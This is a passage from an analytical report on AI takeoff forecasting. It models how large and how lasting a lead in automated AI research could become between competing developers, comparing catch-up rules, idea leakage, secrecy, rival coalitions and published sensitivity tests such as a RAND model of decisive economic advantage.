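### If only the leader speeds up

The example so far assumes that both developers automate their research on the same day. If only the leader does, its growth rate rises to 11, while growth from the follower's own research stays at 0.55.

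| Rule | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 times | 14 times | 15 times |
| Logarithmic | 15 times | 85 times | 900 times |
| Logistic | 18 times | 180 times | 17,000 times |

Even the 900-fold gap may be an underestimate. Under the logarithmic rule, leaked ideas are improving the follower's software by the end of that year six times as fast as the leader improved its own before takeoff. The follower would have to absorb all of these ideas without better AI, and the exponential rule requires it to absorb them even faster. The logistic rule seems the most realistic of the three for a follower that hasn't automated its research, because it limits how fast the follower can copy.

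*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that resembles this case. Its supporters think that once AI automates AI research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Besides automated research, that conclusion requires the follower to automate late and leaks to stay slow.

The follower might automate soon after the leader. Under the logarithmic rule, if it automates three months later, the gap after a year is 66-fold. That is wider than the 39-fold gap if both had automated at the same time, but far below 900-fold.

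A follower may even benefit from waiting. In a short forum post, Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival with access to GPT-8 could then use it to train GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models, so the leader's progress would speed up the follower's research too. Whitfill questions whether OpenAI could stop its models from helping competitors, legally or technically. OpenAI could prevent this by keeping GPT-8 for its own use, but it would then lose the revenue from selling it.

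### How secrecy could slow the leader

These examples hold the leader's pace fixed whether or not its ideas leak. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how improvements at one developer raise the research productivity of others. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

- **a** is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research.
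- **χ** (chi) is the share of that gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system.
- **σ** (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

Each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but the effect fades if R is below 1. When several developers learn from one another, the outcome depends on a combined number for the whole network, which Burtsev shows can exceed 1 even if no single developer's does.

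For example, suppose each of two developers has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. The combined R is 1.1, so progress accelerates. If the leader stops its own ideas from leaking but still learns from the follower, the combined R falls to 0.7, because the follower can no longer improve the leader's ideas and pass them back. Hoarding therefore ends the acceleration that was supposed to make the lead decisive.

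Burtsev calls his scenarios demonstrations and doesn't measure how much real companies gain from one another, so they show only that this is possible. If the leader's own R is above 1, the leader can keep its ideas secret and still accelerate.

### How large a lead would have to be

Nobody has established how large a gap in software efficiency would be decisive. In the example where both developers speed up, the gap reaches a factor of 10 after about five months under the logarithmic and logistic rules, but never under the exponential one. It reaches a factor of 100 after 11 months under the logistic rule and 21 months under the logarithmic one. Two forecasters who both use the logistic rule, or both use the logarithmic one, could therefore disagree about whether a decisive lead will emerge within half a year, if one thinks a factor of 10 is enough and the other thinks it takes 100.

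The threshold may not be a ratio. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI could be decisive against today's systems but not against a rival whose AI is only slightly behind. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level, AI beats everything weaker, including the level just below. If so, a lead of a few weeks might be enough, but otherwise a leader could have superintelligence and still face a rival that could resist it.

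All the gaps in the example look modest when measured in years of ordinary research. A 39-fold gap is 3.3 years of progress, and a 900-fold gap is 6.2 years. Kokotajlo's historical argument required a lead of 30 years, though in technology generally, not just software. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain is ahead by about 20 years of ordinary research, and DeepCent's AI is still strong enough to bargain with.

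A threshold in calendar time has a different problem, because progress during takeoff is uneven. *Agreements Have a Clock* models an 18-month takeoff, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway and three months for the rest. A three-month lead is therefore a small advantage at the start but half of the takeoff's total progress at the end. One of the paper's calculations treats a secret advance as decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, but that figure is also an assumption.

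#### One rival or several

The leader has a smaller lead over rivals who pool their ideas than over each rival alone. Suppose two followers, each half as fast as the leader, start pooling their ideas when research speeds up, and half of one follower's ideas duplicate the other's. Together they work at 75 percent of the leader's pace. Under the logarithmic rule, the gap after a year is a factor of 7 instead of 39, and the steady gap is a factor of 16 instead of 243.

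Rivals can also reduce the lead by pooling their chips. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, so everyone else combined has four times as much. Against a coalition that large, a 39-fold lead in software would be about a 10-fold lead in effective compute, and an 8.3-fold lead would be about 2-fold. Such a coalition is unlikely because it would have to include both China and OpenBrain's American competitors, though they would have a strong reason to cooperate if OpenBrain seemed about to dominate them all.

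#### From software to weapons and factories

A software lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Suppose algorithms stop improving after ten more halvings of training cost. The leader reaches that limit first, and the follower keeps improving until it catches up. The table shows how long the leader has the best possible software to itself.

| Assumption | Time until the follower reaches the limit |
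|---|---|
| Both speed up, exponential rule | 4 months |
| Both speed up, logarithmic rule | 5 months |
| Both speed up, logistic rule | 6 months |
| Both speed up, nothing leaks | 9 months |
| Only the leader speeds up, logarithmic rule | 28 months |

In every case except the last, a leader that needs a year to design, build and deploy new weapons loses its software advantage before they are ready. It may still have the weapons several months before the follower does. It could launch cyberattacks much sooner, because they need no factories.

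The size of an industrial lead depends on how fast industrial output grows. If two economies are otherwise the same and output doubles every year, a six-month head start makes the leader's industry only 41 percent larger than the follower's, and a ten-week head start makes it 14 percent larger. For six months to produce a 100-fold advantage, output would have to double about every four weeks. A leader with a 243-fold software advantage can therefore have only slightly more industry than the follower, at least at first.

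Forethought's condition that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest is a different kind of threshold, because it concerns the country's starting share of output, not its lead in software. A country with a large lead in algorithms could still fail to meet it.

### Published sensitivity tests

The most extensive test comes from Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on whether a lead in AI could become permanent economic dominance. It models a leading and a following bloc and tracks the gaps in their technology, their use of AI and their hardware. The equation for technology is:

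rate of change of x = φ + λ × x + β × z

- **x** is the logarithm of the technology gap.
- **φ** (phi) is a temporary head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months before it fades.
- **z** is the gap in how widely the two blocs use AI, limited by their hardware.
- **β** (beta) is how much a bloc learns from using AI.
- **λ** (lambda) is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth.

If λ is negative, the equation has the same form as the logarithmic rule, with −λ in place of c. If λ is positive, the technology gap grows faster as it widens, because better AI helps the leader build better AI. None of the three rules in the worked comparison has this feedback.

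Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with λ between −0.30 and 0.50 and counted how many produced a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. The share ranged from 39 to 62 percent, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. Lowering the threshold to 50-fold would raise the share by only about one percentage point.

Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ. Sytsma drew λ evenly across its range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should have had a positive value. By that estimate, the gap reached 100-fold in nearly four-fifths of simulations with a positive λ and in only about one in twenty with a negative one. The length of the head start mattered much less than the sign of λ. Extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of simulations that reached the gap by 16 percentage points when investment responded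 quickly and by 20 when it responded slowly.

These percentages aren't probabilities for the real world, because they depend on the range chosen for λ. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so most simulations include an intelligence explosion by assumption. The upper limit also contains a guess about leakage. Sytsma calculates it as:

λ = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

Here 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software, and m, which he sets at 4, is how many times faster that growth becomes when AI does the research. He assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general (s = 0.5) and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains as a lasting gap after diffusion and imitation (θ = 0.25). These values give a λ of about 0.5. At that rate, the logarithm of the gap would double in 17 months if nothing else affected it, so a 3-fold gap would become a 9-fold one. If half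 of the speed-up remained, λ would be about 1 and the same change would take eight months. If a tenth remained, λ would be about 0.2.

The lower limit of Sytsma's range, a λ of −0.30, may err in the opposite direction by understating how fast algorithms spread. At that λ, diffusion alone would take more than two years to halve the logarithm of the gap, compared with eight months under the logarithmic rule in the worked comparison. The range comes partly from studies of how fast the value of past research declines, and algorithms may spread much faster than that.

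The simulations also don't vary the shape of the catch-up curve, which Sytsma leaves for future work. He says in a footnote that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, fewer cases would diverge, and gaps that would have grown forever would instead be very large but finite. The logistic and exponential rules differ in nearly the same way.

One set of simulations tested a late response, in which the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, then restricted the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The strongest version of this response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without a positive λ, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. A fivefold lead may therefore be nearly decisive if the gap feeds itself, even though the leader is still far from dominating anyone.

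Sytsma leaves open whether a 100-fold income gap would bring military dominance, because that depends on deterrence, institutions and political choices. In a summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he adds that the model leaves out alliances and other third parties. The model also predicts a slower takeoff than most forecasts. Its median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

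*Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month through diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap narrows. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

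The paper shows that catching up takes longer when diffusion is reduced. A rough calculation from its equation suggests that the 12-month catch-up time would rise to about 20 months if nothing leaked and fall to about 9 if leakage were twice as fast. Leaks matter less here than their 81 percent share suggests, because the follower's own research keeps accelerating as it gets more chips. The six- and twelve-month figures come from judgements in an AI Futures Project example, so they aren't independent evidence about diffusion.

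Most other forecasts can't be used for such a test. Davidson's full takeoff report has a chapter on sensitivity, and the AI Futures Model varies many of its inputs, but both, like GATE, model only one developer. AI 2027 gives DeepCent a single path in each ending, and Dean gives single estimates for spies, security levels and DeepCent's lag, with no equation connecting them. Forethought's equation for national economies has no term for diffusion. Coefficient Giving's calculator lets users change the lag between rich and poor countries, but that lag is a delay in using machines rather than in learning how to build them.

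### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the assumptions in the worked comparison by how much they change the gap after six months. It changes one assumption at a time from a baseline that uses the logarithmic rule, with both developers ten times faster. In that baseline, the gap is 12-fold after six months and 39-fold after a year.

| Assumption | Range | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 1 year |
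|---|---|---|---|
| How much research speeds up | 5 to 20 times | 4.1 to 105 times | 7 to 1,270 times |
| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from its own research | 90 percent to none | 2.8 to 39 times | 4.2 to 124 times |
| How much leakage speeds up | 10 times to not at all | 1.7 to 12 times | 1.7 to 39 times |
| Whether the follower's research speeds up too | Yes or no | 12 to 85 times | 39 to 900 times |
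| Starting lag | 3 to 12 months | 6.3 to 27 times | 11 to 147 times |
| Shape of the catch-up curve | Exponential to logistic | 7.1 to 16 times | 8.3 to 135 times |
| Theft of the leader's model on the first day | Yes or no | 8.7 to 12 times | 32 to 39 times |

The order depends partly on the ranges. Someone confident that research would speed up exactly tenfold could ignore the top row. A later theft would also rank higher, because it would remove a larger gap. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a huge lead is unlikely if states can always steal the leader's weights and have the skill to use and improve the model.

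The pace of research comes first because a faster pace lets the leader discover more before its rivals respond. Limits on how far software can improve could reduce this effect, since at 20 times the ordinary pace the leader would use up ten halvings of training cost in less than four months.

The share of its progress that the follower makes itself is the second most important factor in the predicted lead, although outsiders can't infer this share from today's lag. When research speeds up, a follower that finds 90 percent of its improvements itself continues almost as fast as the leader, while one that copies all of them depends on leaks that haven't sped up. After a year, the gap is a factor of 4 in the first case and 124 in the second.

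In this example, faster leakage and automation by the follower have equally large effects. In practice they would probably occur together, because a follower with good AI researchers could copy ideas faster as well as discover more of its own. Changing one assumption at a time therefore probably understates the gap between the best and worst cases.
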